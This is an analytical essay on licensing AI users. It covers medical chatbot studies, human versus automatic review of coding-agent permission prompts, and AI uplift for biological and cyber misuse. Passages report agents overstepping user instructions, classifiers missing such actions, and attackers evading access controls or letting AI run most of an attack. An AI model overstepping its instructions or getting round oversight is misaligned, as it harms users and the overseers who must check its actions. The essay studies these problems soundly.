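In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of several hundred new US Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient licensing of dentists. Recruits from the strict states had no better teeth, but dental work there cost more and dentists earned more. The strict states may have had better dentists, with higher prices keeping some patients away, but the public's teeth would still have been no better overall.

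Requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%, according to *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020). Childbirth was so dangerous in the early twentieth century that even this small percentage meant many lives, and midwives attended about half of all American births at the start of the century. States and cities introduced the requirement at different times between 1900 and 1940, so Anderson and colleagues compared maternal deaths before and after each law with deaths in places that had not yet passed one.

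The two results are compatible. All the dentists already had a licence, so Kleiner and Kudrle measured the effect of making an existing standard harder to meet. Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of introducing a standard where there had been none, when some midwives had no formal training. A modest first requirement may remove the most dangerous practitioners, while later ones mostly remove competitors.

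Wider research on licensing is consistent with the evidence on dentists. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two of the 12 studies it examined, while most studies of prices found an increase. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato and colleagues, 2024) examined a website where people hire workers for home repairs. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, though, because a homeowner can be happy with wiring that later causes a fire.

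These studies also concern people who sell a service to someone else. A patient can't easily judge a dentist, so there is a case for having an examiner do it. Many people use a chatbot for themselves, and the midwifery result is weak evidence on whether they should need a licence. It is more relevant to people who use AI to advise clients or treat patients, who often need a professional licence already.

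### Which part of a licence does the work

A driving licence combines teaching, selection, staged exposure and the threat of losing the licence. Staged exposure has the best evidence. The threat of losing the licence works when the penalty comes quickly, and selection can help if the test measures the right skill or if there was no standard before. Teaching by itself has the weakest record, which weakens the case for the proposed AI licences, since they consist mostly of a short course.

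An AI version of a graduated licence would limit what a new user's agent can do, without requiring a course or examination. The agent might start with a low spending limit, no power to delete files permanently and no access to other people's data. The provider could lift each limit after some weeks of use without trouble, and could enforce the limits far more reliably than the police can enforce a teenage driver's curfew. People who only use AI for simple tasks, such as writing a birthday poem, would not notice the limits.

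Lifting limits as users gain experience assumes that they become safer with experience, which is true of drivers but may not be true of people using AI. New drivers' crash rates fall steeply during their first months of driving alone, so limits during those months apply when the risk is highest. If people become less careful with an agent as they get used to it, the provider would lift the limits at the wrong time.

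The evidence for safer machines is stronger than the evidence for lessons, and on roads the estimated benefit is far larger. But the estimate of 613,501 lives saved by better vehicles comes from a country that already licensed drivers. It doesn't show how those vehicles would have performed with untested drivers, including people who couldn't see the road, so it doesn't establish that a society could drop the licence and rely on safer machines alone. The graduated licensing figures are also limited, because they cover a narrow age group. A 15.5% fall in crashes among 16-year-olds prevents few crashes in total because there are few 16-year-old drivers.

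In Kahane's figures, the credit due to safer vehicles depends on whether they are counted before or after everything else, and either order is correct. Between 1960 and 2012, vehicle occupant deaths per mile travelled fell by 81%. Vehicle technology alone would have cut the rate by 56%, and everything else alone by 57%. If the 1960 rate is set at 100 and vehicle technology is counted first, it lowers the rate to 44 and everything else lowers it to 19, so vehicle technology accounts for 56 of the 81 points. If everything else is counted first, the rate falls to 43, and vehicle technology accounts for only the remaining 24 points.

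"Everything else" includes motorways, faster ambulances, less drunk driving and the baby boomers growing out of their teens, so it doesn't measure the effect of licensing either. Much of the fall came between 1965 and 1975, when licences and examinations were already universal.

The demand for driving tests extends to cars without human drivers. In 2024 Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's testing centre for autonomous vehicles, called for a national test that self-driving cars would have to pass before using public roads (Fortune, 2024). Under his proposal, the cars would need to be safely engineered and also pass the test.

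## Whether untrained users can supply the judgment safety relies on

A passenger in a self-driving car only has to choose a destination, but a woman on warfarin who consults a chatbot must tell it which medicines she takes and notice if its answer is wrong. If she lets an agent order her tablets, she must also stop it before it buys the wrong ones. Pharmacists spend years learning to take a history and spot a bad prescription. Researchers have tested how well other people manage, mostly with medical questions and with agents that write software.

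### Telling the system what matters

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps ordinary people with a medical problem. The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each person read up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the reader had the symptoms. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five next steps, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best step for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

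The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, so the chatbots made people worse at working out what was wrong. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

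The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when the model had the full scenario. One reason is that people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The omissions in the other nine are understandable, since someone with a terrible headache may not know to mention a stiff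 neck, which a doctor would ask about.

The larger loss, at least 34 points, came afterwards, when the right answer had appeared in the conversation and people didn't use it.

The participants were paid £2.25 and were reading about symptoms rather than feeling them. Real pain might make people more careful, or less able to type a full account. The models are also old.

### Newer models, mostly tested without people

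Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but didn't know whether the people using them would also do better. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

Many tests of newer models don't involve users, so they can't settle whether untrained users can supply the judgment safety relies on. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about lungs and breathing to three models in July 2026. Specialists judged 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74.0% of Grok 4.1's. On the 50 questions that described an emergency, the models recommended too little urgency in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases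 respectively. But the researchers had excluded any question too incomplete to support a clinical judgment, and Bean's participants tended to send incomplete questions.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that begin with a vague message. In one, the patient reports throwing up and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. They tested three models in July 2026. All three began with advice on coping at home, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines.

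Across the 12 combinations of case and model, nine first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the remaining case, a patient with chest pain, all three models listed emergency signs and asked questions. The models were therefore less careful with patients who didn't know they should be alarmed than with the one whose complaint already sounded alarming. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients and one run of each case per model.

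Hua and colleagues also summarise an evaluation of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was often less urgent if the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a registry entry for a much larger trial that again used human participants. The trial, which finished in July 2025, had 6,360 participants and compared help from an AI chatbot with ordinary internet searches. Its results would be the most direct check on whether the British finding holds elsewhere.

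### Systems that ask first

If people don't know which details matter, the system can ask for them. Hua and colleagues repeated their test after giving the models a short general instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before offering any advice. Premature home-care advice fell from nine of the 12 first replies to none. The model also wrote a summary that the patient could read out to a nurse or doctor in ten of the 12 conversations, up from none. But the models still missed important questions, and only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines at the start.

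People don't seem to mind the delay when a model asks clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask such questions while showing its best answer so far in a separate column. They had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order. Participants found the questioning version more helpful and better tailored to them. The researchers all worked for Google, and they didn't measure whether the advice was right.

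A questionnaire goes further, because users choose from fixed answers and the program decides what to ask next. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared a questionnaire with a chat on the same symptom-checking website. Both used the same medical software.

| | Questionnaire | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 100,533 | 16,357 |
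| Share of users who finished | 73% | 54% |
| Typical time taken | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Symptoms and risk factors recorded (median) | 32 | 36 |

The chat gathered a little more information than the questionnaire from users who finished, but far more chat users gave up. People chose which version to use, so those who completed the chat may have been more patient. The researchers worked for the company that makes both versions, and they didn't measure accuracy. But the design probably explains why 13.3% of chat users reported a recent stressful situation, compared with 1% of questionnaire users, since only the chat included an open question about recent changes.

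Questionnaires can perform well in tests without users. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, a symptom checker gave the right level of urgency in 91% of real cases that had gone wrong because somebody misjudged the urgency. The study cites a review in which laypeople were right 47% to 62% of the time. But no worried patients filled in the form, so this comparison has the same limitation as the 94.9% in the British experiment.

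If a form asked "Do you take aspirin?", the woman on warfarin would only have to answer yes or no, rather than remember to mention it. That works for drug interactions because somebody can list the drugs, but no form could cover everything people ask a general-purpose chatbot.

### Recognising a wrong answer

The chatbots in the British experiment suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgment added less than five percentage points.

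Two participants sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person could not see the first one's answer, and nothing about the advice looked odd. Another participant, asked to explain a choice, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some people did better. Bean and colleagues saw participants steer a chatbot away from its mistakes, and one apparently withheld a symptom on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. This is a clever way to check a chatbot, but it is risky if the withheld symptom is the important one.

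Feeling well informed is a poor substitute for checking. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms, and surveyed another 546. Interviewees said AI helped them judge how serious an illness was. Survey respondents who rated the AI's explanations more highly also felt more able to judge their symptoms sensibly. The survey could not show whether they were right, and the British participants would probably have given similar answers about conversations that misled them.

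Professionals can also accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed doctors who assess skin problems each answered 16 questions with an AI model's help. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the doctors became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the false answers. Training gives someone a chance of recognising a bad answer, as it did for the pharmacy researchers who caught OpenEvidence's dangerous dose, but it doesn't guarantee that they will check.

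### Stopping a harmful action

Agents that can delete files or send data often show the user a permission prompt first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. The important measure is how often people catch the dangerous ones.

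To test users' judgment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, which automatically reviews each action. The company gives enough figures to work out the full table of results.

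| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89.0%. The testers became less careful over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat.

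Someone might hope to get the best of both by keeping the person as a second check. If the two made their mistakes independently, a person who catches 13.6% of commands would catch about 16 of the 116 that the automatic check missed. The share that at least one of them caught would be

1 − (0.110 × 0.864) = 90.5%

which is only a point and a half better than the automatic check alone. The real gain was smaller still. Testers caught six of the 116, so together the two blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Commands that looked harmless to the classifier may well have looked harmless to people too.

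The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could wipe out a month of her own work. Anthropic, which sells the agent, also has an interest in the result. It reports that customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 143 and 937 is so wide that these two factors probably explain only part of it.

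Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own setting and an AI model graded the sessions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, reports that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Even an untrained user knows what she meant, so whether she agreed is the one question she should be able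 to answer better than the classifier.

That may also explain why people are choosier about plans. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of them. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's goal, whereas a permission prompt may contain a line of code. Users surely reject some plans because of taste rather than danger, but the rejections at least show that people read the plans.

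Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems that a business depends on, but it has stopped asking them to review most other work. In August 2026 it made the automatic check the default for individual and team customers of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Many people who can't read code will therefore no longer see a prompt for each action. Based on these figures, that probably makes them safer.

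### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It helps explain why a patient trusts a confident answer and why a developer clicks "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people take fluent writing and the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. A language model can produce both even when it is wrong.

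Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" describes a related problem. When an automated system takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the system is doing. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens. This is the hardest part of the job, and the operator has to do it out of practice and with little idea of how the trouble began. Better automation makes these moments rarer, which leaves the operator even less prepared for them.

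The operators Bainbridge described had skills they could lose, but someone who has never written a program and asks an agent to build one starts where an engineer might end up after years without practice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the knowledge they would need to supervise it.

Asking users for approval more often can make them less likely to catch a dangerous action. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. Suppose also, simplifying Anthropic's figures, that users catch 17% of dangerous actions in their first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about all 100 actions, the user has an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one. If a filter instead selects the 50 actions it rates riskiest, and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, the user's chance rises to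 about 15%, with half the interruptions. The shorter list is better as long as the filter includes the dangerous action at least two-thirds of the time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same pattern in a computer simulation of a reviewer who tires. Sending every action for approval let through more danger than sending about two-thirds of them.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent needs their permission to act, often many times an hour. Early evidence suggests that people do adapt, but by checking less. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over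 time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. This could be reasonable if the agent has earned their trust, but it would also undermine a graduated licence for AI users.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't obviously solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI reviewer. When setting rules, participants mostly chose "ask me", and then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

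### Trained people tire too

If ordinary people can't describe their symptoms, judge an answer or stop an agent, perhaps they should have to learn how and get a license before they use AI.

The trouble is that much of the worst evidence comes from people who already know the job. Anthropic's testers were professionals. Salerno's respondents worked in software, and only 47.7% of them said that they read permission requests carefully, which is probably a flattering estimate. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is especially awkward for licensing, since nobody forgets what a dangerous command looks like in an afternoon. Attention fell, and an examination mostly tests knowledge. (The people who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as working faster.)

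A supporter of licensing could answer that the older professions relied on retests and the threat of losing the licence as well as an examination, while a paid tester faced nothing similar. This is a good reply, but it supports retesting and penalties for working professionals, and is hard to apply to someone who asks an agent to sort her holiday photographs.

Human review can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to carry out tasks on websites that contained manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching a recording of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. They could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions. For ten of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising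 than when working alone. They avoided it equally often for four and less often for two. Averaged over all 16, they avoided it 85% of the time when supervising and 72% when working alone.

Part of this result is due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the better test of the human supervisor. People working alone avoided them 33% of the time on average, compared with 54% for people supervising the agent. So rare, well-timed prompts seem to make people pay attention. But only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, and none of them had to respond to a long series of prompts first.

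Supervision also had drawbacks. People looked mainly at what the agent had selected, and reported noticing manipulative designs less often than when they worked alone. They often avoided a trap by abandoning a task that looked wrong, without working out what the trap was. Abandoning the task is good protection against a dishonest shop and needs no expertise, but it helps a patient less, because she still has to deal with her illness.

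### Whether training helps

There is little direct evidence on training people to use AI safely. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching users which errors to expect, how to tell a fluent answer from a correct one and how to notice when their attention is slipping. They also suggest regular practice without AI, breaks and taking turns at supervision. These proposals are sensible and draw on research on automation, but they have not been tested.

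One promising idea is to plant known errors among an agent's actions to see whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this once with each tester to measure attention. An employer or provider could do it regularly and suggest a break or retraining to anyone who missed an error. Users would lose some privacy, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that employers would use the scores to judge their staff. Unlike an exam, however, this method tests what people do in the middle of a long session.

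The brief defibrillator instructions and Britain's hazard perception test both suggest that training can work when it is specific. A lesson in listing every medicine and symptom might well have helped Bean's participants, who had trouble describing a case. A course seems much less likely to keep somebody alert at the sixtieth permission prompt.

Even where a lesson would work, it has to be weighed against changing the system. In Hua's small test, a few sentences of instruction to the models eliminated premature home-care advice. A provider could add similar instructions for every user at once, including those who would never have taken the lesson.

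## Whether the need for skill held back misuse

Lack of training makes honest users less safe, but it may also have protected everyone else from dishonest ones. A person who wanted to break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus used to need years of practice, and few people with that practice wanted to do either. Many people fear that AI has removed this protection. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

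1. Some very harmful acts need knowledge or practice that few people have.
2. Few of the people who have it want to commit those acts.
3. AI supplies it to people who don't have it.
4. Therefore, more of the people who want to commit those acts will be able to.

The protection comes from the first two premises together. Suppose a country has 200,000 specialists who could carry out a mass attack and 200 million adults who couldn't, and that one person in a million in each group would do so if able. The country would then have, on average, 0.2 specialists willing to attack and 200 other willing people who lack the skill. If AI gave everyone the specialists' skill, the number of capable attackers would rise about a thousandfold. Nobody knows the real numbers, and any of the premises could be wrong.

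### How rare the skill is

In biology, people often call the missing skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is gained through practice and hard to write down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, argue that this term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

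If Jia and colleagues are right, the first premise is weaker than it looks. But at that rate the United States trains more than a million people in a decade, and almost none of them ever uses a disease to attack anyone. Among people with some training, lack of motive has probably prevented far more misuse than lack of skill.

Past attacks are too few to settle whether the need for skill held back misuse. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its members included trained scientists, so a science degree was evidently not enough. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an American army laboratory, who had all the skill he needed, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

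Long training may also have worked as informal vetting. A student spends years among teachers and colleagues who might notice something is wrong, and ends up with a career to lose. The anthrax case suggests that colleagues can miss a great deal, but someone who gets the same knowledge from a chatbot in an afternoon never meets them.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the third premise, conducted in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants worked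 for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The trial found no benefit on its main measure, but with so few successes it could not rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

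Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded about six days sooner in the cell-growing task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so the estimate is only suggestive. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for work that people learn by watching.

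In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biological experience difficult questions and programming problems, with no laboratory work. The tasks came from eight sets relevant to biological risk. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. Experts had also attempted four of the sets, without AI and with only 15 to 30 minutes a question, and the novices with AI outperformed them on three.

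The blog post thinkingaides' *Novice Uplift?* points out that the multiplier describes a rise from about 5% to 17%, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. (These rounded figures don't divide to exactly 4.16, presumably because the multiplier comes from a statistical model.)

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and programming on a computer |
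| Time allowed | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Result without AI | 6.6% finished the core tasks | About 5% correct |
| Result with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks | About 17% correct |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The results differ partly because an AI model can answer a written question by itself, so the person only has to pass the answer on, while in a laboratory somebody still has to do the work by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the 4.16 figure reflects the models' ability more than what the people learned.

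The two teams also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted each correct answer, while the main measure in the laboratory trial counted only people who completed all three core tasks. Because few did, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The top of the trial's range almost reaches the bottom of the computer study's range, so the two results are less contradictory than they appear from the figures 0.79 and 4.16 alone.

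Bad advice explains some of the rest. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 (21%) completed the task, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. The paper found that many of the 56 had also asked for extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the 12 successes give a rate of 41%.

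The 29 may have been more skilled to begin with, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But the result still means that wrong answers from the models, as well as poor manual skill, held people back in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, which would remove part of that barrier.

### What is known about later models

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. One of the earlier trial's researchers gives some of the reasons in an essay published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models during it. The researcher proposes running such trials about every six months.

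Most of the newer evidence comes from testing the models without novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, November 2026) describes how OpenAI asked its model to predict the results of unpublished experiments and to run a simulated laboratory. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older test questions no longer provide new information. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real risks.

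The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a known virus. A beginner might not be able to follow that guidance, but novices with these models would probably do better than those in the 2025 trial.

Even a large improvement in laboratory success would not lead to an equally large increase in attacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Skill is only one obstacle, and the trial removed some of the others by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory.

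### Whether help to experts matters more

Critics say the novice trials test the wrong people. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may already have a laboratory. If the critics are right, experts will benefit from a better model long before novices do, and a trial of novices will give a very late warning.

There is some evidence that AI can help experts plan serious harm. In 2026 Anthropic had PhD-level biologists plan a catastrophic scenario on paper, with and without AI. The plans made with AI scored 0.64 on average and those made without it scored 0.37, though no plan was fully workable. In its essay, METR says that trials of experts are needed but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score research that nobody has done before.

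Real cases also involve professionals. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful in order to study them. Anthropic concluded that "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls, but it did not conclude that an attack was imminent.

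By contrast, national security experts in a survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite thought AI's main danger was lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. The disagreement may come from how the cases were found, since a beginner whose first clumsy question is refused may never become a case.

Whether specialists or amateurs add more danger depends on how much AI helps each group. Suppose that in the imaginary country with 0.2 dangerous specialists and 200 dangerous amateurs, a specialist's attack succeeds one time in ten and an amateur's one time in 10,000. Each group then accounts for 0.02 expected successful attacks. If AI doubles the specialists' chances and does nothing for the amateurs, all the extra danger comes from specialists. But if it also raises the amateurs' chances to one in 1,000, the amateurs add 0.18 expected successful attacks and the specialists only 0.02.

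The critics are therefore probably right about the recent past, but they could be wrong within a few years. Before then, the many people with a biology degree but no specialist experience may become dangerous.

### Cybercrime

The evidence that AI has weakened the skill barrier is stronger in computer crime, because an agent can do much of the work itself. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. The correlation should be much stronger if only skilled people could do serious damage.

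The highest-scoring accounts belonged to people who used AI inside networks they had already broken into, not just to prepare for an attack. The attacker with the maximum score of 100 used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers, but had built a system that let the AI carry out most stages of an attack by itself.

These figures have serious limits. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Skilled attackers are presumably better at avoiding detection, so the sample may be missing people who would have made the correlation stronger.

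The scoring system is also Anthropic's own. It adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. A beginner who relies on the model for everything may gain points for its contribution, which would weaken the link between skill and score regardless of how much skill matters in real attacks. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have managed without AI.

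Anthropic's case reports also support this. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) said that people with "few technical skills" had used AI for operations that once took years of training. A year later, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made a stronger claim: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its examples include a political activist, several people seeking money and a state spy. Each kept up a campaign against several victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

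People could already commit some computer crimes without much skill. Criminals could rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, from the people who wrote it. Unlike a rented program, which does one job, an agent can adapt to whatever it finds on the victim's network.

Computer crime also gives an unskilled person much faster feedback than biology does. A program usually works or fails within seconds, and the agent can read the error message and try again with almost no effort or expense. Cells take days to grow, and a beginner may not realise for a week that something went wrong. Automated laboratories could narrow this difference, which is a good reason to keep track of who can use them.

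### What could replace the skill barrier

An examination for AI users could not replace the skill barrier, because it would not reveal what they intend. Anthropic explains in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that sophisticated attackers rely on the overlap between beneficial and harmful biology to keep "plausible deniability". A malicious researcher could give the same correct answers as an honest one and an equally good explanation for their work.

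Vetting doesn't directly reveal intent either, but it identifies the user and lets the provider withdraw access. Trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology already work this way.

The rules on explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs, are a close comparison. A 2019 European Union regulation lets members of the public buy some of these chemicals above a set strength only if they have a licence and a legitimate purpose. It allows no licences for other chemicals on the list, because the public has no legitimate use for them at that strength. According to EUbusiness, national authorities must carry out a security screening, including a criminal background check, before issuing a licence. If a company applies, they should also consider the background of the people who run it.

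Britain has a similar system, in which the Home Office issues the licences. Applicants must explain what they want the chemical for, but they are not tested on their knowledge of chemistry. Buyers must show the seller their licence and photo identification.

It is hard to tell how well these permits work. European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) records that the 2019 regulation replaced one from 2013. The European Commission adopted a programme in June 2020 to collect data on the new regulation's results and impact. But bombings are rare, so a fall from one year to the next could easily be chance. A person who can't buy one chemical may try another, or use a knife. Counting refused licences would not show how many attacks the refusals prevented. The best argument for the permits is that they burden most people very little, since few households need strong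 versions of these chemicals.

AI companies have copied much of this design. They offer ordinary models to everyone, require permission for some dangerous abilities and ban others completely. They still mostly lack an equivalent of the EU regulation's rules on reporting suspicious transactions, which cover the whole supply chain, so a buyer who worries one shop may come to the attention of the authorities. Anthropic shares information with the authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

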